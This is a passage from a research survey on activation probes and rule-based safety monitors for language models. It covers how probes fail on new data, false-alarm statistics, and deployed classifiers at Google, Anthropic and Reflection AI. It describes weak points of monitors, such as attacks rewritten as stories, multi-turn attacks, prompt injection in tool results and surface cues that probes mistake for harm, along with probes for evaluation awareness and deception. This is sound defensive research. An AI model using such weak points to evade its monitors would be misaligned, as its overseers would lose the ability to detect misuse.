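R²-Guard's rule layer accepts any set of scores between 0 and 1, so a developer could replace its classifiers with probes without changing the rules. The main worry is that probes on the same activations may make the same mistakes. An indirect rule helps when two scores contradict each other. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's similar rules for traffic signs almost stopped working when all the concepts came from one shared network. More encouragingly, R²-Guard's rules still added 1 to 4 points when a single guardrail supplied every score. But those guardrails were trained extensively on harm categories, and probes might not produce equally useful contradictions.

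ShieldAgent would need larger changes to work with probes, because it only accepts facts that are true or false. It would have to average its comparison over the possible combinations of facts. Many of its conditions concern things outside the model, such as whether a user has permission to delete a file. This can be checked reliably in a database, while a probe could at best detect whether the model represents the user as authorised.

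Probes would also need to be well calibrated at low scores. With 35 categories and strict direct rules, a score of 0.01 for each absent category multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 1.4, while a score of 0.05 multiplies them by 6. For a harmless text with a direct score of 0.2, the probability of "unsafe" would rise to 26% in the first case and 60% in the second. A small upward drift in all the probes could therefore cause false alarms throughout the monitor, even if no probe would raise an alarm alone.

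## How individual probes perform on unfamiliar data, and what that does to a rule

A probe's scores often change when the text comes from a new source. The effect on a rule depends on how badly individual probes fail and whether they fail together. Most tests so far cover probes trained on broad labels such as "harmful", but a few cover narrower concepts such as deception or personal information.

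### New datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two public datasets. On new prompts from these same sources, the probes were right at least 98.8% of the time. But they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. They also flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless instructions in another collection, Dolly.

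Some of these probes did worse than random guessing. One flagged 4.8% of the harmless instructions but only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. The cause may be grammar, since the harmful training set in that case consisted of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands. A probe that learned to classify questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do very well on familiar data but miss the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which are commands. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

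Training a probe on one source of harmful prompts and one of harmless ones is an extreme case. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, training probes on all but one dataset at a time and testing them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the test prompts came from the training datasets. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Varied training data therefore prevented a collapse in performance, but a large gap remained. Part of the gap probably reflects different definitions of "malicious", since some datasets contain requests for dangerous advice and another contains attempts to get a password out of a chatbot.

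Results also vary widely around the average from one dataset to another. With one fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 99% of a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, but only 43% of HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and 17% of ordinary business emails. The same kind of probe on a small Qwen model caught none of the tool attacks.

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points, and the worst lowered it by 1.75. A second classifier, given only the activations, identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. The method that lowered accuracy removed the directions this second classifier used, so the activations seem to mix information about the source with information about harm.

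A probe may need a new threshold on unfamiliar data even if it still ranks prompts fairly well. When Oldfield and colleagues tested their probes on three new datasets without changing the threshold, the probes still caught most harmful prompts but raised many false alarms. On ToxicChat, a linear probe caught 79% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the non-toxic ones. Since only about 7% of that dataset is toxic, about two thirds of the alarms were false.

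### Cues that probes mistake for the concept

Wang and colleagues tested what their probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in four datasets with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of two of the datasets, the false-alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes had apparently learned how requests in harmful datasets are phrased.

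The probes had also learned to react to alarming words. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar data, so a probe could score well there without recognizing harm. The models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful, answering correctly for at least 96.5% of prompts in each of four datasets. But those datasets did not include XSTest or the altered prompts, so it is unclear whether asking the model would have avoided the same false alarms.

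Concept probes have similar problems. A probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored had an AUROC of 1.00, which fell to 0.50 when an auditor deleted the tag in the prompt that marked the user as free-tier. Deleting a random stretch of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The auditor concluded that the probe detected the tag rather than the belief. I find this less conclusive than it looks, because the tag was also how the model knew it was being monitored. Without the tag, the belief should disappear too, and even a perfect probe would fall to 0.50. Replacing the tag with the same fact in different words would be a better test.

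*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the cue, a prompt's format, from the concept, whether the model is being tested. Probes meant to distinguish tests from real use classified more than 94% of real-use prompts as tests when the prompts were formatted like a benchmark. The researchers then trained new probes on paired data in which the format no longer predicted the context, and these probes learned to tell tests from real use.

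### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same subject

A security analyst who takes malware apart uses much the same vocabulary as a criminal who wants to spread it. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on 450 pairs of requests with this kind of overlap. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz checked by hand that each had one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic.

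For the main probe, Schwarz separately averaged the activations for 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, then scored each new prompt by its position along the line between the two averages. Schwarz set the threshold to catch 95% of another batch of harmful prompts. On ordinary test data, the AUROC was at least 0.996 for all five models. The table shows the results for the main set of 70 pairs.

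| Probe | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.70–0.86 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression, same training data | 0.80–0.89 | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Methods fitted to 3,008 requests in 43 categories | 0.94–0.97 | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The rates in the second row also cover two nonlinear classifiers, and the third row covers only three of the models. The broader training data helped a great deal, but on the other sets of pairs these probes caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful requests.

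The simple probe scored the harmful request in a pair higher than the legitimate one 83% to 93% of the time. But a legitimate request about malware could score higher than a harmful request about something milder, so no single threshold worked well across pairs. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs, the two error rates averaged 23% to 33% on the rest.

These probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which seems to contradict the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found. The two studies used different layers, training data and thresholds, and any of these could explain the difference. But Schwarz also trained a classifier that only counted words, and it flagged 4.8% of the safe XSTest prompts and 66% of the legitimate requests in the pairs. XSTest questions may look different from AdvBench commands. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is therefore weak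 evidence that a probe can tell dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

Training on the pairs themselves mostly solved the problem. For three models, the AUROC on new pairs rose to between 0.98 and 0.995, and it was at least 0.93 on two other sets of pairs. However, a word-counting classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, and adding activations to text-only classifiers did not clearly improve them. The difference between the two kinds of request was largely visible in their wording. Neither kind of classifier can check whether someone who claims to have permission really has it.

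### More favourable results

Some probes transfer well to unfamiliar data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that identify situations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. It reports that probes trained only on synthetic conversations had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world datasets and performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors.

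Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared that concept with two others: whether a reply could harm a person, and whether it follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six test sets. For the first two concepts, 80 synthetic conversations were enough to bring probes on the main model within a few hundredths of the best AUROC. Probes for instruction-following needed several times as many.

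The difference between concepts came mainly from how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on another. Checkervarty trained probes on real examples of one kind and tested them on the other kinds. The AUROC was 0.87 for high stakes, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for instructions. When the training and test examples were of the same kind, all three concepts needed a similarly small number of examples. A developer can make the same comparison before deployment using only synthetic data.

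These probes detected more than the topic. Three of the four test sets for harmful replies pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless answer, so a probe that detects only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.5. The probes reached 0.93 to 0.97. The test data were not entirely new, though, because the models that wrote the training conversations had received a description of each kind of test conversation. Also, the harmless answers in one of the three sets were standard refusals, which are easy to recognise.

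Real examples of misbehaviour may also be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on 1 to 10 spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC by 0.045 on average for the best types of probe. A similar test on dishonest answers showed a gain of 0.055. On text messages, which the spam probes had not been trained on, the gain shrank to 0.012, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3 points. The extra harmless examples therefore helped mainly on data like the probes' training data. Doubling the number of spam examples with synthetic copies helped about as much as adding the same number of real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse.

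Adding an instruction to the prompt can help probes detect unfamiliar attacks. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction asking the model to classify the input, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. They held out one dataset at a time, as in Fomin's earlier test. The instruction improved detection in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.936, and the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 51%. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised the AUROC almost as much, but on this model it lowered detection at the 1% rate. David and Fomin tested only probes for malicious input. A composed monitor might need a separate instruction for each concept, which would reduce the computation that probes save.

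### Updates to the model

The data can also become unfamiliar when the developer changes the model. The same text then produces different activations, while the probe stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two models and applied 12 routine updates. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, had that effect in 43% to 54% of tests. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70.

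Across all the updates, the probe for personal information had large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for a probe that separates unsafe prompts from ones that only look unsafe. After an update, a rule that combines the personal information probe with that last probe would often have one reliable input and one unreliable one. A small drop in AUROC can also come with a larger drop in detection. The harmfulness probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 10 percentage points.

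Most of the damage was repairable. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model, fitted a transformation from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC, a lenient criterion that all 111 damaged probes in the repair experiment met. The probes for personal information and harmfulness recovered almost completely. One transformation covers a whole layer, so a composed monitor with twenty probes on that layer would need no more repair work than a single classifier, although the operator still has to know that the model was updated.

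Changes to a model that are larger than a routine update are likely to degrade probe performance more. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), probes trained on the chat versions of a Mistral and a Llama model had AUROCs of about 0.97 or higher on familiar data from those versions, but only 0.72 and 0.70 on the corresponding base models.

### One failing probe in a rule

Suppose a rule uses three probes. Each detects its concept in 95% of the conversations that contain it and wrongly reports it in 2% of those that don't. Unsafe conversations contain all three concepts, safe ones contain none, and the probes make independent errors. An AND rule then catches about 86% of unsafe conversations (0.95³), and an OR rule raises false alarms on about 6% of safe ones (1 − 0.98³). The table shows what happens if one probe gets worse.

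| | AND: caught | AND: false alarms | OR: caught | OR: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probes work as expected | 86% | 0.0008% | 99.99% | 6% |
| One detects only 60% | 54% | 0.0008% | 99.9% | 6% |
| One has 40% false alarms | 86% | 0.016% | 99.99% | 42% |

One failing probe can therefore ruin an AND rule by missing its concept, or an OR rule by reporting its concept too often. An AND rule tolerates false reports from one probe, while an OR rule tolerates missed concepts only if unsafe conversations contain several concepts. The OR rule catches 62% of the conversations that contain only the failing probe's concept, and a few of those catches come from false reports by the other two probes.

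These failures shrink only slightly when the probes make errors on the same conversations. The AND rule can never catch more unsafe conversations than its weakest probe does. By the Fréchet bounds, with one weak probe it catches between 50% and 60% of them, however much the misses overlap. The OR rule with one oversensitive probe has a false-alarm rate between 40% and 44%.

Shared errors matter far more for the false alarms of an AND rule. Suppose 5% of safe conversations contain alarming words, and each of the three probes independently misfires on 40% of these and on nothing else. Each probe still has a false-alarm rate of 2%, but the rule's rate is 0.05 × 0.4³ = 0.32%, which is 400 times as high as if the errors were independent across all safe conversations. If the monitor moves to a service where half of all safe conversations contain such words, such as a help forum for programmers,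 the rule's rate rises to 3.2%. If the probes always misfired on the same conversations there, it would be 20%.

An AND rule can still prevent false alarms that a single classifier would raise. A classifier that has learned alarming words may flag the question about killing a Python process, and a probe for threats may make the same mistake. GAVEL's rule against racist content would not trigger an alarm, because it applies only if the model is also creating content about an ethnic group. This works if at least one required concept is missing and its probe does not fire. False alarms can still occur if alarming words or a typical phrasing set off all the probes at once, or if a harmless text contains every concept, as the shop newsletter does.

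Schwarz's pairs are difficult for a related reason. The harmful and legitimate requests in each pair share a topic, so a probe for "malware" should fire on both. A rule needs a second concept to separate them, such as "asks for help to infect someone else's computer", and its accuracy on these requests then depends almost entirely on that concept's probe.

### Whether narrow concepts transfer better than broad labels

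Rozenfeld and colleagues argue for using concepts because a detector for a broad harm learns the topic along with the offence. If so, probes for narrower concepts should perform better on unfamiliar data. No published study seems to have tested this by training narrow probes and a broad harm probe on the same texts, then comparing them on the same new data. The robustness tests of GAVEL and R²-Guard compare whole monitors that also differ in their training.

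The closest test concerns deception, a single concept that still covers quite different tasks. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), four of five deception probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on one unfamiliar dataset, but the best probe reached only 0.706 on another. Whether an answer was deceptive depended on the instructions in the training data and the first dataset, but on what the answer said in the second.

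In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) split deception into types such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They trained a probe for each type by telling a model to be honest or to deceive in that way, then tested the probes on ten datasets. A general deception probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on a small validation sample reached 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

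That last figure overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its test results, and the best of many scores is partly luck. In further experiments on synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe often beat the general one. A live monitor would not have this information, so it would have to run all the probes and combine them, perhaps with an OR rule that adds up their false alarms. Training on familiar data also helped much more than using narrower concepts. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

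In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) combined narrow probes but did not compare the combination with a broad probe. They trained 55 probes for categories such as employment scams and weapons, and used the highest score as the combined score. Average accuracy was 90% on familiar data, but the combination averaged 65% on HarmBench and a set of school maths problems. The weights of the 55 probes also pointed in nearly the same direction, so the probes would probably make many of the same mistakes. The training may have caused this. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary Alpaca instructions, so any sign that a text did not come from Alpaca would help all 55. GAVEL's detector has to tell each concept from the other 22, which should make its scores more distinct.

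Other results count against a simple link between narrowness and robustness. In Duan's tests, the probe for personal information had the narrowest concept and degraded most after model updates, although some of those updates changed how the model handled personal information. Of Checkervarty's three concepts, "high stakes" is arguably the vaguest, and it transferred best. Sparse-autoencoder features are often narrower than a harm label, but in Fomin's tests a classifier that used them did worse than one that used raw activations for Llama and better for Gemma.

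The clearest improvements came from training data that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it, as in Schwarz's pairs and the evaluation-awareness experiment. Such data are easier to write for narrow concepts, which may give those concepts an indirect advantage. For "tells someone to click a link", a developer can produce hundreds of texts that mention links without telling anyone to click. For a broad concept such as harm, it is much harder to list everything harmless that resembles it.

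## Performance at a fixed false-alarm rate and in deployed systems

An operator runs a monitor at one threshold, whereas AUROC averages performance over all thresholds. Suppose every unsafe conversation scores higher than 92 of 100 safe conversations and lower than the other eight. The monitor's AUROC is then 0.92. If the operator accepts at most five false alarms per 100 safe conversations, the threshold must be at least as high as the sixth-highest safe score. Every unsafe conversation scores below that, so the monitor detects none of them.

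A small change in AUROC can likewise come with a large change in detection. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) traced many false alarms to a few high-scoring tokens in harmless expert text, such as biological terms in a scientist's question. They trained probes to average the eight highest-scoring stretches of 16 tokens, so that one word could not trigger an alarm by itself. In one comparison, AUROC rose from 97.4% to about 98.2%, while detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 35.55%. A rule layer like GAVEL's may also be prone to false alarms from a few high-scoring tokens, because it counts a concept as present once the concept's score passes the threshold at any point.

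### An audit of four monitors

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested four monitors the way an operator would use them. Gao first chose the unit on which to count alarms. If a person has to review an agent's whole task whenever the monitor fires, a single alarm anywhere in a harmless task leads to an unnecessary review, so the unit is the task, and its highest score decides whether there is an alarm. Gao then set each threshold on safe units kept apart from the training data and applied it unchanged to the test data.

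The table gives results for monitors that combine a probe with features of the text. In MUP, the monitor predicts whether the stakes are high in conversations from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, who built the high-stakes probes. In LASR, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, an agent receives a tool result containing an attacker's hidden instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a browser agent will fail at a task in customer-management software.

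| Setting | Safe units for the threshold | AUROC | 5% budget: caught | 5% budget: false alarms | 10% budget: caught | 10% budget: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

No monitor met Gao's requirement of catching 80% at both false-alarm budgets. The 80% figure is Gao's own choice, and some operators would accept 72%. The activations clearly helped in MUP and LASR, where text features alone caught 38% and 61% at the 5% budget.

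The gap between ranking quality and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate was largest in AgentDojo. One probe there, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. At the 5% false-alarm budget it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% budget it caught four. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC ranks single attempts, while each case consists of ten attempts at the same task, and the highest of several safe scores tends to be well above a typical one. But detection was still poor when only the first attempt was counted. The combined monitor then caught 2 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, and text features alone caught 5.

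At the 10% false-alarm budget, the main AgentDojo probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 19%. If the test cases had come from the same population as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The user tasks were new, although the model and the code were unchanged. Results also differed widely between kinds of task, which can't be seen from the averages. At the 5% budget, every correct alarm came from a simulated Slack workspace.

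In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe for low false-alarm rates. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget it raised the detection rate from 78% to 81% and reduced false alarms from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by AUROC would therefore have picked the worse probe for that budget. A similar version for the 5% budget failed, catching only 57%.

The AgentDojo test has two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance, and it covers one attack, one layer and one small model. It shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can be useless as an alarm, but not how often this happens.

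### Why a 5% budget needs 59 safe cases

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent safe units for setting the threshold, and Gao's procedure declined to set one. The reason is a short piece of probability. The most cautious threshold the data can support is the highest score among the safe cases. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all safe cases would exceed, so that any threshold below t breaks the budget. The highest of m scores falls below t only if all m of them do, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ for independent cases. An operator who wants 95% confidence therefore needs

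0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

and so at least 59 safe cases. With 23 cases, the chance of breaking the 5% budget is 31%. Even a 10% budget needs 29. The browser monitor never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate of zero was meaningless.

A false-alarm limit of 1% requires 299 safe cases, and a limit of 0.05% requires 5,990. The cases have to be independent, so ten checks on the same session don't count as ten cases.

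The minimum number of safe inputs is enough to set a threshold, but not an efficient one. With 69 safe inputs in MUP, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest safe score to meet the 5% false-alarm limit. A new safe input exceeds the highest of 69 others only about 1.4% of the time, so the monitor stayed well below the limit and missed some unsafe inputs that a lower threshold could have caught without exceeding it. With 372 safe requests in LASR, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score.

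### How false alarms add up over a session

A monitor that checks an agent repeatedly has many chances to be wrong. If each check on a safe task has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If 20 checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate and err independently, their combined false-alarm rate is 64%. For ten checks with the same individual rate, the combined rate is 5% if their false alarms always coincide and 50% if they never do.

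Real errors seem to fall between these extremes. In the tests by Alfano and colleagues, the recurrent classifier for cyber misuse flagged 0.80% of the pieces in harmless sessions. The test sessions averaged about 19 scored pieces. If harmless sessions were about that long and the errors were independent, about 14% of harmless sessions would have triggered an alarm. The actual figure was 5.4%, so the errors apparently clustered in certain sessions.

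Adding a rule layer increases the number of checks that can raise a false alarm. Nine rules applied at each of 20 steps make 180 checks per session. If each rule misfires on 0.1% of checks and the errors are independent, 16% of safe sessions will have at least one false alarm, or 18% if no two errors ever occur in the same session. Keeping the share of safe sessions with a false alarm to 5% would require each rule to misfire on no more than 0.028% of checks, assuming independence. Certifying that one rule meets this limit takes about 10,500 independent safe checks.

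Certifying the final alarm takes only 59 safe sessions. The highest score in each session already reflects every rule, every step and any overlap in their errors, so the operator doesn't have to estimate these separately.

### Thresholds on the probes or on the final alarm

The false-alarm budget should therefore apply to the final alarm, counted once per session. But tuning a probe's threshold to reduce false alarms can change what the name of its concept means, as in the earlier newsletter example.

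Alfano and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem, because harmful requests and harmful help from the model needed different thresholds. They first set each threshold on its own kind of text, using the same false-alarm rate for both. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until the monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. They did not compare this method with others.

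A rule layer could use a similar method. Developers would calibrate each probe on labels for its own concept and leave it alone. Each rule r would produce a soft score and have a reference level bᵣ, and a session's score would be

max over all rules and steps of (score of rule r − bᵣ)

The operator would then set a single cut-off on this number, based on safe sessions that were not used to choose the reference levels. One noisy rule could still cause all the allowed false alarms, so the log should record which rule caused each one.

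This also complicates the promise that an operator can change policy by editing a line of text. Every edit changes the session scores, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old cut-off. Recalculating the cut-off takes little time if the concept scores are stored. But an operator who keeps revising rules until they look good on the same 59 sessions is fitting the rules to those sessions, and will eventually need new sessions.

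### Probes as a first filter

Probes often do poorly when few false alarms are allowed. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the high-stakes probes from McKenzie and colleagues caught about 43% of cases, compared with 55% for a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But the probes needed roughly a million times less computation than comparable language-model monitors.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore ran the probe on every case, sent only those that scored near the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. This worked better than either monitor alone across a range of computing budgets. It helped even when the language model was small and less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made partly different mistakes.

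Staging helps most when the first monitor can escalate a case without blocking it. Suppose a probe escalates 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless conversations, and a second monitor then flags 90% of the escalated attacks and 1% of the escalated harmless conversations. Together they catch 85.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The probe alone would need an extremely high threshold to reach that rate. But the second monitor can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't escalate. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, jokes about serious subjects lowered the probe's score, so such cases may never reach the second stage. The second monitor can more easily correct the probe's false alarms, such as its high-stakes rating of "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit".

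Adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the large Llama model's. The probes consistently underestimated the stakes, which does little harm in a filter but would distort a probabilistic rule layer.

McKenzie and colleagues also raise the idea of running more than 50 concept probes at once and prioritizing conversations that are both high-stakes and deceptive, but they did not test it. This would be a composed monitor with an AND rule. Certifying it as a first filter with a 5% escalation budget would take 59 safe sessions, compared with 5,990 for blocking at a 0.05% false-alarm rate.

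### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, based partly on research by Kramár and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The table compares the probe they selected with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a linear probe that averages over all tokens.

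| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| False alarms, very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Missed, short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed, attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
| Missed, attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
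| Missed, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in prompts of up to a million tokens, because a short harmful request barely changes the average. The selected probe fixed this even though its training data contained no long prompts. It still missed over 40% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

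On the weighted error measure, the selected probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. Sending about 8% of prompts from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a combination of the two can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap. All these figures come from test sets, some drawn from user traffic, not from the deployed monitor. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 alarms per million ordinary prompts, which may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check but probably not if it blocks the user.

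### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers to screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse 0.38% more harmless queries.

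Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that first design with separate classifiers for input and output, then compared it with three successors. They counted an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
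| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the last system, a linear probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned language model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the language model at 0.45. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the language model's scores than a second language model's scores did, which helps explain why combining the probe with the language model worked well.

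The probe's clearest benefit was lower cost. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the original system. But a rebuilt version of the original had a rate of 0.073%, and the two-stage system without a probe had a rate of 0.036%. The evidence that the final system is also the most secure is weak, because testers found one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts, and at the previous system's rate we would expect 1.7.

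The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a monitor runs on live traffic but cannot act. It counts all flagged queries, so the false-alarm rate is lower if some of them were real attacks. The rate is per query, so a user who sends 50 harmless queries would have up to a 2.5% chance of at least one refusal if errors were independent. The detection rate cannot be measured on live traffic because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed.

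### Long agent sessions

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built their classifier to monitor agent sessions of up to about 220,000 tokens. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 94% of harmful sessions. In 28% of them, the first alarm came only after the first harmful piece, which may be too late to prevent damage. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% reduced the share of harmful pieces caught from 93% to 65%.

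The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the type of traffic. With the same thresholds, the classifier flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions from a public collection, 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions and 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment data. An operator who confirms that the classifier meets a false-alarm budget on coding sessions could therefore exceed that budget many times over after opening the service to security professionals.

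Running the classifier on an extra graphics processor reduced the agent's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the agent's existing processors reduced the speed by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The classifier cut the success rate of recorded attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had no chance to adapt because it had never received feedback from the classifier.

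### Named concepts and rules in live use

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, alongside automated investigators that work in several stages, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. No published account seems to describe a deployed monitor that applies written rules to named concepts in a model's activations. Anthropic and Reflection AI use written policies to create or label training data, but their monitors output a score, so an alarm can't be traced to a particular clause of the policy.

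Rule-based monitors probably run fast enough for deployed systems. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 small Boolean monitors at once alongside a nine-billion-parameter model, which kept 97% to 98% of its normal output speed. Some of those monitors were synthetic, so the test does not measure accuracy. On the 24 benchmark tasks described earlier, their real rules were about 3 points less accurate than the best ordinary probes. They took the concept names from machine-generated descriptions, which they acknowledge are sometimes vague or wrong. They did not test the rules on live traffic.

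Google's and Anthropic's results show that classifiers without named concepts can use little enough compute for large services, and Anthropic's also show a very low refusal rate on live traffic. Neither company's paper compares its system with a rule layer, so the choice of design is not evidence that rules would have done worse. The companies may have used the labels and tools they already had. A direct test would run a composed monitor in shadow mode next to the existing classifier, set both to the same false-alarm rate per session, and have people review a sample of the sessions where the two disagree.

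## Whether people can audit such a monitor

Rozenfeld and colleagues call GAVEL "inherently interpretable" because anyone can see which rule fired and on which tokens. They illustrate this with sample conversations but don't measure how well people use the information. Auditing involves several tasks, and a monitor may help with some but not others.

| Task | What the auditor has to get right |
|---|---|
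| Reconstruct an alarm | Which rule and concepts caused it, and what would have prevented it |
| Find a wrong alarm | Which alarms in a batch are false or rest on a wrong concept |
| Predict a decision | Whether the monitor will flag a new conversation |
| Spot a missing rule | Which harmful behaviour no rule covers |
| Change a policy | Which outcomes an edit will alter |

### A log entry for the phishing rule

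Suppose a user asks for a fake bank notice and GAVEL flags the draft. The log entry might look like this, with invented scores and thresholds:

| Condition | Highest score | Threshold | Result | Text at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create content | 0.97 | 0.60 | Present | "Dear customer" |
| Click | 0.91 | 0.55 | Present | "click below to verify" |
| Provide | 0.22 | 0.50 | Absent | – |
| Personal information | 0.41 | 0.50 | Absent | – |

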